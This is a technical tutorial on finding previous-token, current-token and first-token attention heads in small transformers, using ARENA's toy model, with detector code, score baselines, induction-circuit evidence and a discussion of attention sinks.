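# Detecting previous-token, current-token and first-token attention heads in toy transformers

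## How the three head types are defined and scored

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts at each position which token comes next. Its attention heads copy information into each position from earlier positions or from that position itself. In small models, many heads follow a simple rule. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the current one, a current-token head to the current position, and a first-token head to the first position of the text.

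Finding these heads is a beginner's exercise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a trained network has learned. The exercise comes from the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which its *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants* describes as a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for people moving into technical AI safety. ARENA's exercises are free online, and *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists twelve sets in the interpretability chapter. This exercise is in the second set, "Intro to Mech Interp", which ARENA's announcement, *New ARENA material*, recommends doing before some of the later ones.

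The detector is a few lines of code. It averages a handful of cells in each head's table of attention weights and labels the head if the average passes a threshold. Most problems come from the first two rows of the table.

### The attention pattern

Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the learned embedding of the token at that position. Every head reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. This description and most of its vocabulary come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

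A head first multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To find how much position d should read from position s, it takes the dot product of the query at d with the key at s and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. A causal mask M then adds minus infinity wherever s lies after d, so that no position can read from the future. Finally the softmax function exponentiates the numbers in each row and divides them by the row's total:

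A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head + M)

The result A is the attention pattern, a square matrix with one row per destination and one column per source. The entry A[d,s] is the fraction of destination d's attention that goes to source s. All entries are nonnegative, each row sums to 1, and every entry above the main diagonal is zero. The only nonzero entry in row 0 is therefore A[0,0], which is exactly 1 in every head of every causal transformer, trained or not.

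Once the attention pattern A is computed, the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, and an output matrix maps the mixture back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues separate the QK circuit (query and key weights), which determines where a head reads, from the OV circuit (value and output weights), which determines what it writes. Two heads can have the same pattern and write quite different things. The three scores below use only A, so they measure only the QK circuit.

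### The toy model

ARENA's students look for the heads in a transformer with two layers of twelve heads each. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, part of a third-party companion course, the model has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, heads of 64 dimensions, a context of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,278. It has no MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers in a standard transformer) and no LayerNorm (which rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it).

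Leaving out MLPs and LayerNorm makes the model unusually easy to inspect. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues, who also worked on attention-only models, had much less success understanding MLPs. Without MLPs and LayerNorm, the softmax inside the heads is the only nonlinear step. Recording all 24 attention patterns on a text and holding them fixed makes the model's output a linear function of its input tokens, so the patterns are the only part that is hard to analyze.

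The third peculiarity is how the model handles position. Attention alone does not account for token order, so a transformer needs a separate signal for each token's position. Many models add a position vector to the residual stream at the start. ARENA's model uses a scheme called "shortformer", which adds position vectors only when the head computes queries and keys, not values. A head can therefore use position to choose where to read, but it cannot copy a position vector into the residual stream for later heads to use. According to the companion page, induction heads (heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it) form two to three times earlier in training under this scheme.

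Elhage and colleagues used a similar scheme, and they explain how it lets a head attend to a relative position. Suppose the position vectors are sinusoidal, either by design or through training, so that position p is a set of pairs (cos ωp, sin ωp), one for each of several frequencies ω. Moving one step along the text rotates each pair by a fixed angle ω. A single matrix can perform all these rotations at every position, and the QK circuit can contain that matrix. The positional part of the attention score between d and s is then a sum of terms cos(ω(d − 1 − s)), which all reach their maximum at s = d − 1, giving a previous-token head. Without the rotation, the terms become cos(ω(d − s)), which peak at s = d and give a current-token head.

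A first-token head needs a simpler mechanism, since position 0 only needs a key that matches nearly every query. That key can come from either the position vector for 0 or the token there. TransformerLens, the Python library the exercise uses to inspect the model, puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0 by default, so the first token is always the same. Turning this default off changes what the first-token score measures.

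### Three averages

On a plotted pattern the three types are visible at a glance. A current-token head shows a bright main diagonal, a previous-token head a bright stripe one step below it, and a first-token head a bright left-hand column. Each score is the mean of the cells in question. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* describes the notebook's previous-token score in just this way, as the average weight one step below the main diagonal. For a text of n tokens, with positions numbered from 0:

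| Head type | Cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Current-token | A[d,d], main diagonal | sum of n cells, divided by n |
| Previous-token | A[d,d−1], diagonal below it | sum of n − 1 cells, divided by n − 1 |
| First-token | A[d,0], column 0 | sum of n cells, divided by n |

The previous-token score has one cell fewer because position 0 has no predecessor. All three lie between 0 and 1.

A detector runs the model once on some text while storing every intermediate result in a cache, takes the pattern of each head in turn, computes the averages and compares them with a threshold:

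```python
tokens = model.to_tokens(text)        # puts BOS at position 0
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, remove_batch_dim=True)

for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    for head in range(model.cfg.n_heads):
        A = cache["pattern", layer][head]     # [destination, source]
        scores = {
            "current":  A.diagonal().mean().item(),
            "previous": A.diagonal(-1).mean().item(),
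            "first":    A[:, 0].mean().item(),
        }
        labels = [k for k, v in scores.items() if v > threshold]
        print(f"{layer}.{head}", scores, labels)
```

For the toy model this gives 72 numbers, three for each of 24 heads. (The library also has a more general tool, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, which compares patterns with a template.)

The most likely bugs are indexing errors, and identical scores across a whole layer almost certainly indicate one. The cached tensor for a layer has the order head, destination, source. If the code takes `[:, 0]` without first selecting a head, it gets row 0 of every head instead of column 0 of one head. Row 0 is always a 1 followed by zeros, so every head in the model gets the same score, 1/n. If the code swaps destination and source, it reads the stripe above the diagonal instead of the one below it. The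 mask sets the entries above the diagonal to zero, so every previous-token score is 0.

arena-in-12-weeks offers a more thorough check: recompute one head's pattern from its cached queries and keys, then confirm that it agrees with the cached pattern, that the rows sum to one and that no weight lies above the diagonal.

### One head, two labels

Take a text of four tokens and a head with this pattern:

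| | source 0 | source 1 | source 2 | source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destination 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| destination 1 | .9 | .1 | 0 | 0 |
| destination 2 | .2 | .7 | .1 | 0 |
| destination 3 | .1 | .1 | .7 | .1 |

By eye this is a previous-token head. Wherever it has a real choice, it puts about 70% of its weight one step back. The scores are:

- current: (1 + .1 + .1 + .1) / 4 = .325
- previous: (.9 + .7 + .7) / 3 = .767
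- first: (1 + .9 + .2 + .1) / 4 = .55

With a threshold of 0.4, the head gets both the previous-token and first-token labels, but the first-token label is an artefact. Row 0 can only attend to itself, so it adds 1 to the first-token and current-token sums whatever the head does. In row 1, the previous token is also the first token, so the 0.9 there counts towards both labels. These two rows supply 1.9 of the 2.2 in the first-token sum. If the averages leave them out, the scores become 0.1 for current, 0.7 for previous and 0.15 for first, and the head keeps only the correct previous-token label.

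Even a perfect previous-token head, with a weight of 1 on the preceding position in every row that has one, scores 2/n on the first-token measure for a text of n tokens, because rows 0 and 1 each put a weight of 1 on the first token. On four tokens the score is 0.5, and more training would not lower it.

Each row sums to 1, and from row 2 onwards the current, previous and first positions are three different cells in the row. So if the averages skip rows 0 and 1, the three scores cannot add up to more than 1. A head can then get at most two labels with a threshold of 0.4, and at most one with a threshold of 0.5 or more if its score must exceed the threshold. Neither limit is guaranteed on short texts if the averages include rows 0 and 1.

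Double labels are sometimes right, though. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends either to the current token or to the previous one. Such a head could score near .5 on both measures, and both labels would be fair. Its average scores would be the same whether it split its weight evenly between the two positions in every row or put all of it on one position in half the rows and on the other in the rest, so distinguishing these cases requires looking at the attention pattern.

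### What an indifferent head scores

The natural baseline for a score is a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position it can see. Row d of its attention pattern has d + 1 visible positions, so each gets 1/(d + 1) of the attention.

The main diagonal of such a head contains 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. These values sum to the harmonic number Hₙ, so the current-token score, their average, is Hₙ/n. Column 0 contains the same values, so the first-token score is also Hₙ/n. The diagonal below the main one starts a row later, at 1/2, and has n − 1 cells, so the previous-token score is (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1).

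| Tokens n | Even head: current and first | Even head: previous | Flawless previous-token head: first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .61 | .42 | .67 |
| 4 | .52 | .36 | .50 |
| 10 | .29 | .21 | .20 |
| 20 | .18 | .14 | .10 |
| 50 | .09 | .07 | .04 |
| 100 | .05 | .04 | .02 |

On a three-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens would pass a threshold of 0.4 on all three measures. It would still pass the current-token and first-token measures on prompts of up to six tokens (H₆/6 = .41), so testing on a five-word prompt is close to worthless. A paragraph is long enough for the same code to work well. At fifty tokens, the even-attention baseline is around .09 for current-token and first-token scores and .07 for previous-token scores, so a score of 0.4 is more than four times the baseline.

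Even at fifty tokens, the first four rows contribute H₄ = 2.08 of the total H₅₀ = 4.50, so 8% of the rows produce 46% of the current-token score for a head that attends uniformly. Skipping rows 0 and 1 also gives all three scores the same baseline, (Hₙ − 1.5)/(n − 2), or about .06 at fifty tokens, so they can be compared directly. The correction is small on long texts (row 0 adds just .02 to a score at n = 50), but it takes only one slice in the code.

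The threshold is a judgment call. It has to sit well above the baseline for the length of text in use, but how far above depends on how pure a head must be to earn the label. Trained heads are often impure. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the most important first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the one two back. A strict threshold could exclude it. Printing the scores along with the labels is therefore useful, because a head at .39 and a head at .02 can both miss the threshold and look the same in a list of labels.

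### Which heads turn up

arena-in-12-weeks names 0.7 as a prominent previous-token head in ARENA's toy model. The notation gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 0.7 is the eighth head of the first layer. The page also names two second-layer heads, 1.4 and 1.10, as having strong induction scores.

On repeated text, head 1.4 has the pattern of an induction head, but on ordinary prose it can look like a first-token head, according to the page. Elhage and colleagues describe behaviour that would explain this, in which an induction head attends to the first position when there is no earlier copy of the current token. *See the circuit, then prove it*, another third-party guide to the ARENA exercise, likewise describes the BOS token and the current token as common fallbacks for heads with a different main pattern. The weights of 1.4 are the same in both cases, so whether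 it appears in the first-token list depends on the text the detector ran on, and the list is hard to reproduce without that text.

Scores depend less on content if the attention patterns are first averaged over many sequences of random tokens. Averaging mostly removes the effect of particular tokens and leaves the head's preference for certain positions. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this with 500 batches of random tokens on the two-layer attention-only model that comes with TransformerLens, and identifies head 0.3 as the previous-token head. Such head numbers apply only to one trained checkpoint, even if another model has the same shape.

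The "look-back-two" head in that title also shows a limit of the three definitions. An exercise in the Transformer Circuits Thread states that small transformers often have several heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend to the token two back, though this head comes close to being one that does. Attention weight two steps back lies on the second diagonal below the main one, which none of the three scores includes beyond the first rows. A head like this can therefore be as positional as head 0.3 and still get no label from the detector.

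## Checking what previous-token and current-token heads contribute to induction

The best-understood use of a previous-token head is in induction, where a model predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the sequence. A detector can find the head but cannot show whether later parts of the model use the head's output. Several groups have tested this, and one also found a role for current-token attention.

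### The circuit on A B C A B C

Take the text A B C A B C, with positions 0 to 5 and no BOS token, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. At position 3 the model has to predict what follows the second A. In the clean version that arena-in-12-weeks describes, two heads do this in three steps:

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head copies information about each token one position forward. Position 1 holds B, and the head adds a vector there that amounts to "follows A". Position 2 gets "follows B" and position 3 gets "follows C".
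2. In layer 1, an induction head builds its query at position 3 from the token there, A, and its keys from the vectors that the first head added. The query matches the key at position 1, so the head attends to position 1.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at position 1, which is B, and raises B's probability as the next token.

One position later, the second B matches "follows B" at position 2, and the head promotes C.

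Step 2 is an example of K-composition, in which a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as shifting the keys by one token, so that a search for A lands on whatever came after A. In symbols, let e(t) be the embedding of token t. The previous-token head then contributes this term to the induction head's attention score between destination d and source s:

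A⁰[s,s−1] · e(t_d)ᵀ W_QK W_OV e(t_{s−1})

Here A⁰ and W_OV are the previous-token head's attention pattern and OV matrix, and W_QK is the induction head's QK matrix. The term is large when the token before the source matches the token at the destination, provided the product of the two matrices favours identical tokens. The factor in front is one of the entries of the attention pattern that the previous-token score averages. A high score therefore means the head can pass on this signal at most positions, but it doesn't measure either matrix.

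Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition directly from the matrices, as the size of the product W_QK W_OV relative to the sizes of its two factors, minus the value for random matrices of the same shape. In their two-layer model, only one layer-0 head stood out, the one that attends mainly to the previous token. (The diagram of this result carries a correction notice because a bug in their linear-algebra library introduced an error.) They then checked the eigenvalues of the matrices that should do the matching and copying. These were strongly positive for every induction head, as the theory predicts, which a large product alone would not have guaranteed.

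### Why one layer is not enough

Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so none can use another's output. In a one-layer model, the attention score between positions d and s therefore depends only on what is at those two positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that induction needs a score that depends on the token at s − 1. Only a head in an earlier layer can bring that token's identity to position s.

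A larger size can make up for the missing layer, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can solve the task.

A two-layer model can also build an induction head using position vectors stored in the residual stream. ARENA's toy model keeps those vectors out of the residual stream, so it can't use this method, and the previous-token route is the one to look for.

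### The induction score

To find induction heads, ARENA's students show the model a block of N random tokens twice. Random tokens matter because the model cannot have memorized the phrase. In the second copy, the token after the earlier match always lies N − 1 positions back, so an induction head shows a stripe at that distance. The induction score is the mean weight on the stripe:

score = (1/N) · Σ A[d, d − (N − 1)], summed over the N destinations d in the second copy

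A BOS token shifts the source and destination positions by one each, so the distance between them doesn't change. For N = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an induction score of only about 0.014, so the baseline is far less of a problem for this score than for the three simple-head scores. In the ARENA model, the induction score identifies heads 1.4 and 1.10 as induction heads.

A head that always looked N − 1 positions back, whatever the tokens, would also get a perfect score. Repeating the test with other block lengths exposes such a head, and arena-in-12-weeks recommends both this and a control in which the second half does not repeat the first.

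Published scores average slightly different sets of cells. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) leaves out the last destination and averages N − 1 cells. The ARENA notebook averages the whole diagonal, which includes two destinations from the first copy. At N = 50, including those two destinations usually lowers the values by a few percent without changing the ranking of the heads.

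An error of one in the distance is more serious. At distance N, the code measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is how a duplicate-token head behaves. The blog post *induction heads* describes this mistake in code for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Its author released the code, announced that it had recovered all five published induction heads, and noticed the error two hours later. The tests had missed it because they used the same wrong formula. With the distance corrected, the five heads ranked highest, with scores from .81 to .93, and the next head scored .55.

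### How a head picks out the previous position

The induction circuit depends on the layer-0 head attending to the previous token. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines how head 0.3 does this in the two-layer TransformerLens model, which is a different trained model from ARENA's. It compares where the head attends from position 8 when the model runs on random tokens with only the position embeddings, and then with only the token embeddings.

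With position embeddings alone, the attention score was highest at position 7, followed by positions 6 and 8, which had about the same score. After the softmax, virtually all the attention went to position 7. With token embeddings alone, the average score was roughly the same everywhere except at BOS, where it was higher, and after the softmax virtually all the attention went to BOS. With both, the head split its attention mainly between BOS and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 got about 0.07 each.

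The position embeddings select the previous token, and the token embeddings pull towards BOS. The full score also contains cross terms that neither run measures, because queries and keys each have a token part and a position part. The pull towards BOS matters when setting a threshold because it considerably lowers the head's previous-token score. At most .86 of the attention is left for positions 0 and 7 together, although position embeddings alone would put the previous-token score close to 1.

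The same author found that induction breaks down when the first A is at position 0 with no BOS before it. When the text began with BOS and the first A and B were at positions 1 and 2, the model gave B an average probability of .055 after the second A. With the first A at position 0 instead, the probability was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than seven thousand times lower, and the induction head's attention pattern changed accordingly.

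The position embeddings may be part of the reason, since on their own they do not make head 0.3 attend from position 1 to position 0. But adding the token embeddings restores a normal-looking pattern, so the author suspects the problem lies in either the values of the previous-token head or the queries and keys of the induction head. The tentative explanation is that the model was always trained with BOS at position 0. Whatever the cause, an induction test on this model should keep BOS there.

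### Testing the textbook circuit

A trained model may not use a circuit even if that circuit could do the job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested that account against the computation in a trained model and found that it fit poorly.

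Its model had two attention-only layers of eight heads each and used shortformer positions like ARENA's, but with LayerNorm. The researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head from their attention patterns. They then used causal scrubbing, which takes the paths through the network that a hypothesis implies do not matter and replaces their activations with those from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

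They measured the loss (the model's prediction error) on web text, at tokens where induction helps more than knowing the current token alone. The intact model had a loss of .160. When the induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to .213. Each hypothesis below is scored by how much of this .053 gap it recovers, where 100% means a loss of .160 and 0% means a loss of .213.

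In the textbook circuit, the induction heads' query and value inputs should come only from the token embeddings, and their key inputs only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered when the researchers scrubbed each input separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
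| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add all layer-0 heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leave the previous-token head and three self-attending heads intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. As 2, but treat the self-attending heads as pure current-token heads | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The claim about keys did fairly well on a demanding test, which took head 0.0's attention pattern from another text and kept only the head's output from the previous position. The queries contributed more to the low total. In every row, the joint figure is within two points of the product of the other three (for example, .51 × .79 × .90 = .36), so the errors seem to compound.

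The 35% shows that the induction heads are affected by at least some of the inputs that the textbook circuit leaves out. It does not measure how much of induction the two heads account for, because scrubbing replaces the other inputs with activations from an unrelated text, which can actively mislead the induction heads.

A single previous-token label does not capture the dependence on several tokens that Refinement 2 added. Allowing queries and keys to depend on the current token and the two before it raised the total from 62 to 76%. The researchers suspected that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens match, as in X A B ... X A, than when only A matches.

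### What current-token attention adds

The biggest step in the table, from 35 to 62%, came from admitting the other layer-0 heads. Many of them put substantial weight on the current position. A head that does so adds a transformed copy of the token's own embedding to the residual stream, and it does this in much the same way on every text. By the time layer 1 reads the position, the token's representation is roughly

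e(t) + Σ a_h W_OV^h e(t)

where a_h is the average weight that layer-0 head h puts on the current token. The induction heads learned to read this sum. The textbook test kept e(t) but took the rest from another text, where it usually described a different token. That would explain why the queries, which the textbook derives from the embedding alone, recovered only 51%, and why they rose to 76% once the average attention was back. Refinement 1 also let in whatever average attention the other heads pay to the previous token, so current-token attention does not account for all of the 27 points.

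Some heads do this job without having a current-token pattern. In Redwood's model, heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, attend to every copy of the current token. From the last " Democratic" in a passage, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones too. A layer-0 head in this model computes its values from token embeddings with no position information, so every copy of a token has the same value vector v(t). If all of the head's attention falls on copies of t, its output before the output matrix is

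Σ A[d,s] v(t) = v(t) · Σ A[d,s] = v(t)

because each row of the pattern sums to 1. A head that looked only at position d would write exactly the same thing. Refinement 4 tested this equivalence by replacing the real output of the three heads with what they would write if they attended only to the current token, and by taking the difference from another text. The queries went from 87 to 97%, nearly the 98% that they reached with those heads intact.

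The current-token score counts only attention on the diagonal, so it doesn't account for the equivalence between copies of a token in layer 0. If a head divides its attention evenly among the copies, it puts only .33 on the diagonal at the third occurrence. On a random block shown twice, such a head scores about 1 in the first copy of the block and .5 in the second, or .75 overall, so its score depends on how repetitive the text is. The total attention on all copies of the current token is a better measure of what a layer-0 head writes. In layer 1 the copies are no longer exactly equivalent, because layer 0 has added different context to each.

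The previous-token head did not always attend mainly to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer split a curly apostrophe into two tokens, head 0.0 skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". After "a" it tended to attend two tokens back, and at full stops it often gave the current token more weight than usual. Redwood's researchers wrote a crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, and swapped the head's attention only between positions of the same kind. This raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94% and the total from 86% to 89%. The exceptions are therefore part of how the circuit works, even though they look like noise in a previous-token score.

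All of these percentages come from one small model and from tokens chosen to favour induction. Over all tokens, the same hypotheses recover less.

### Building the step in, or taking it out

If the previous-token head matters because it shifts the keys, then a model whose keys are already shifted should manage without it. Olsson and colleagues tested this with an architecture they call "smeared keys". Each head h gets one extra trainable number α, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a fraction between 0 and 1, and the head mixes each key with the one before it:

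new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

The first key stays as it is. This gives a single layer a key that depends on the previous token, which induction requires and the layer lacked.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much of it, while deeper models acquire it abruptly early in training, as their induction heads form. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed it too, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than they did without smearing. This is good evidence that small models are limited by the difficulty of getting information about the previous token into the keys. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*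 (2024) proposed a similar design that mixes both the keys and the values with those of the previous token.

Removing the heads from a trained model is a more direct test. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) did this in small masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Such models have next-token heads in layer 0 as well as previous-token heads. In a representative run, ablating the main head of either type lowered the induction score by about 2 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability), while ablating a head that looks two positions away lowered it by 0.4 to 0.7. Ablating the previous-token head also shifted the model's predictions towards the answer supported by the next-token route, as expected if the two heads feed separate pathways.

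A related dependence appears in a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2 9B. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave it sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. After sixteen examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. The researchers traced this to a circuit that includes eight previous-token heads. At each surprising answer, these heads attend to the "=" just before it, where the model had been about to predict the ordinary sum, and they seem to record the discrepancy. Later heads use that record to add one to the new answer. When the researchers ablated the previous-token heads, the model returned almost completely to ordinary addition.

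The resemblance to token induction is only partial, because Gemma's previous-token heads feed the later heads' values, which determine what those heads write. In the A B C circuit, the previous-token heads feed the keys, which determine where the induction head attends. The experiment shows that a large model also relies on moving information one position forward, but it does not test whether Gemma copies repeated tokens the way a two-layer model does.

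The Gemma circuit also contains four heads in the last two layers that attend mainly to the current token and to BOS. Together, they work against the off-by-one answer and favour the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues call them consolidation heads because they guess that the heads weigh the two candidate answers, but they acknowledge that the heads' exact role is unclear.

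## Checking whether a first-token head is idle: the attention sink

Attention to BOS is harder to interpret than attention to the previous token, because a head may attend there when it has nothing useful to copy. Each row of the attention pattern sums to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when a text lacks what the head normally attends to. In trained transformers it often goes to the first position, which researchers then call an attention sink.

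Position 0 suits the role of attention sink because it is the only position that every other position can attend to. It can attend only to itself, so later tokens don't affect its residual stream. If every text starts with BOS, then at each layer the residual stream at position 0 is the same vector for every text.

### What a head writes when it reads BOS

Let x_s be the residual stream at position s, and let u_s = W_OV x_s be the vector that a head would write if it put all its attention there. The head's output at destination d is

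output(d) = A[d,0] u_0 + Σ A[d,s] u_s, summed over s from 1 to d

A first-token score near 1 keeps the second term small but does not limit the first. Suppose a head puts .9 of its attention on BOS and .1 on a token whose vector u_s has length 5. If u_0 has length 0.1, BOS contributes a vector of length .09 and the other token contributes one of length .5, so the other token supplies most of the output with a tenth of the attention. If u_0 has length 5 instead, the first-token score is the same, but BOS contributes a vector of length 4.5, and the head adds a large vector at every position.

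The check is therefore to multiply the attention weight by the length of u_0, and to compare the result with the length of the head's whole output:

```python
A = cache["pattern", layer][head]         # [destination, source]
v = cache["v", layer][:, head]            # [position, d_head]
u = v @ model.W_O[layer, head]            # what each source would write
from_first = A[:, 0] * u[0].norm()        # contribution of position 0
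output = (A @ u).norm(dim=-1)             # the head's whole output
```

A head is probably idle at positions where its `output` vector is short compared with those of the other heads in its layer. A short vector can still affect the model's predictions, though, because later weights can amplify it. The direct test is to ablate the head and measure how much the loss rises on the same text.

A head with nearly all its attention on BOS writes nearly the same vector at every position in every text. That vector carries no information about the text, but the rest of the model may have adapted to it during training, so zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, can still hurt performance. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many texts, keeps the constant vector in place. If zero ablation hurts performance and mean ablation doesn't, the head is acting as a fixed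 bias.

In larger models, u_0 is usually short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors were significantly shorter than those of other tokens.

### Head 1.4 on prose and on repeated text

The natural head to test in ARENA's model is 1.4, which looks like an induction head on repeated tokens and like a first-token head on ordinary prose. A constant attention score for BOS would be enough to produce both patterns, by acting as a threshold that a match's score has to exceed. Suppose BOS always scores 6, and each of 50 other visible positions scores 0 unless it follows an earlier copy of the current token. With no match, BOS gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 50) = .89 of the attention. If one position matches and scores 10, it gets .98 and BOS drops to .02.

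A head can show both patterns on a single prompt. For example, if the prompt is BOS followed by two copies of a random 50-token block, a head might attend to BOS throughout the first copy and to the induction stripe throughout the second. Its induction score would be 1 and its first-token score 51/101 ≈ 0.50, so it would get both labels at a threshold of 0.4.

If head 1.4 is idle on prose, its output there should be small and ablating it should barely change the loss. The only evidence arena-in-12-weeks gives for the change of label is the attention pattern, so idleness on prose is a prediction that the check above would test.

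It is better to compare losses position by position than to average them over the paragraph, because prose repeats names and phrases, and head 1.4 may be active at only a few positions. On repeated text, head 1.10 may perform the same function as head 1.4, so ablating 1.4 alone could raise the loss only slightly even though 1.4 is active.

### A head with one job

Guo, Pai and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), on models with one to three layers trained on a synthetic task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character (t, e or a space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger, so "he" is followed by "h".

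The one-layer model had a single attention head and an MLP. The head attended to the previous character from a trigger and to BOS from most other characters. BOS also had the shortest u_s of any position. Zeroing the head didn't affect the ordinary predictions but made the copying worse than random guessing. Zeroing the MLP made the ordinary predictions nearly random, while the copying stayed well above chance. Guo and colleagues call the head active on triggers and dormant elsewhere.

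A detector would probably mislabel this head. If a fraction f of the characters are triggers, its previous-token score is about f and its first-token score is about 1 − f. If f is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.4, the head gets only the first-token label, even though its only function is to copy the previous character.

The sink forms because the MLP already predicts the right probabilities after an ordinary character, so anything the head adds can only do harm. In a simplified version of the model, the logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities) after an ordinary character are

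log p + (e^α u_0 + c) / (e^α + m)

p is the correct distribution, and α is the attention score for BOS. The other m characters all have an attention score of 0, and c is the sum of the vectors the head would write from them. Raising α shrinks the contribution of c. If u_0 adds the same amount to every logit, it doesn't change the probabilities, so a larger α always helps. Guo and colleagues prove that in this case α grows as half the logarithm of training time. A large α also pushes u_0 towards a short vector that adds the same amount to every logit. They call this mutual reinforcement. In the trained model, it continued long after the task was essentially solved.

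The theorem also allows solutions without a sink. For any α, the vector u_0 = k − e^(−α) c, where k is the same in every entry, cancels c. But this relies on the simplifying assumption that character counts are the same in every text. When c varies, no fixed u_0 can cancel it, which may be why the trained models ended up with a large α.

The best evidence for this account comes from replacing the softmax with ReLU, which allows all the weights in a row to be zero. The model still learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps, but the BOS score did not grow and the BOS value vector did not shrink. When BOS was left out of the data, the character at position 0 did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead. A first-token head in a small model may therefore depend more on BOS than on the position.

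Guo and colleagues also found a head much like 1.4 in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Head 25 of layer 16 is a sink on Wikipedia text but not on code. Zeroing it made predictions considerably worse on code but barely affected them on Wikipedia text.

### Explanations of sinks in larger models

These results support the idea that a sink is where a head puts attention it does not need. If so, sinks should disappear when heads have another way to write nothing. According to Guo and colleagues, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* showed that replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, can prevent sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of about that size with gated attention, which adds a learned gate to each head's output. In one comparison, the share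 of heads with a sink fell from 54% to 0.5%, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.6%.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses theory and experiments to argue that sinks limit mixing. Each attention layer mixes information across positions, and too much mixing over many layers can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Attending to a first token with a short value vector reduces the mixing. This explanation is compatible with the resting-place account, which concerns one head on one text, while over-mixing builds up over the whole network. Results from the gated models fit both explanations, because closing a gate also stops a head from mixing.

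Neither account explains how a model recognizes position 0. Two studies from 2026 traced the circuits responsible, and the circuits differ.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest GPT-2. Each of the model's heads adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. The product of this bias with a key raises or lowers the attention score for that key's position by the same amount for every query. This product is unusually large at position 0, because the first MLP turns that position's embedding into a vector with a few huge entries, and the key matrices give those entries a lot of weight.

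The researchers then disabled parts of the circuit and measured the average attention to position 0 on texts of 40 tokens. They counted only destinations in the second half of each text, because earlier destinations have fewer positions to attend to and could inflate the average. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
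| None | .563 |
| Zero the embedding of the first token | .561 |
| Give position 0 the position embedding of position 1 | .017 |
| Remove all query biases | .251 |
| Skip all MLPs | .283 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the huge entries | .367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | .563 |

GPT-2's sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. About half of the sink remains when the MLPs are switched off, but this is weak evidence about models trained without MLPs. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that other architectures lack each of these components and still form sinks, so this cannot be the only circuit that produces them.

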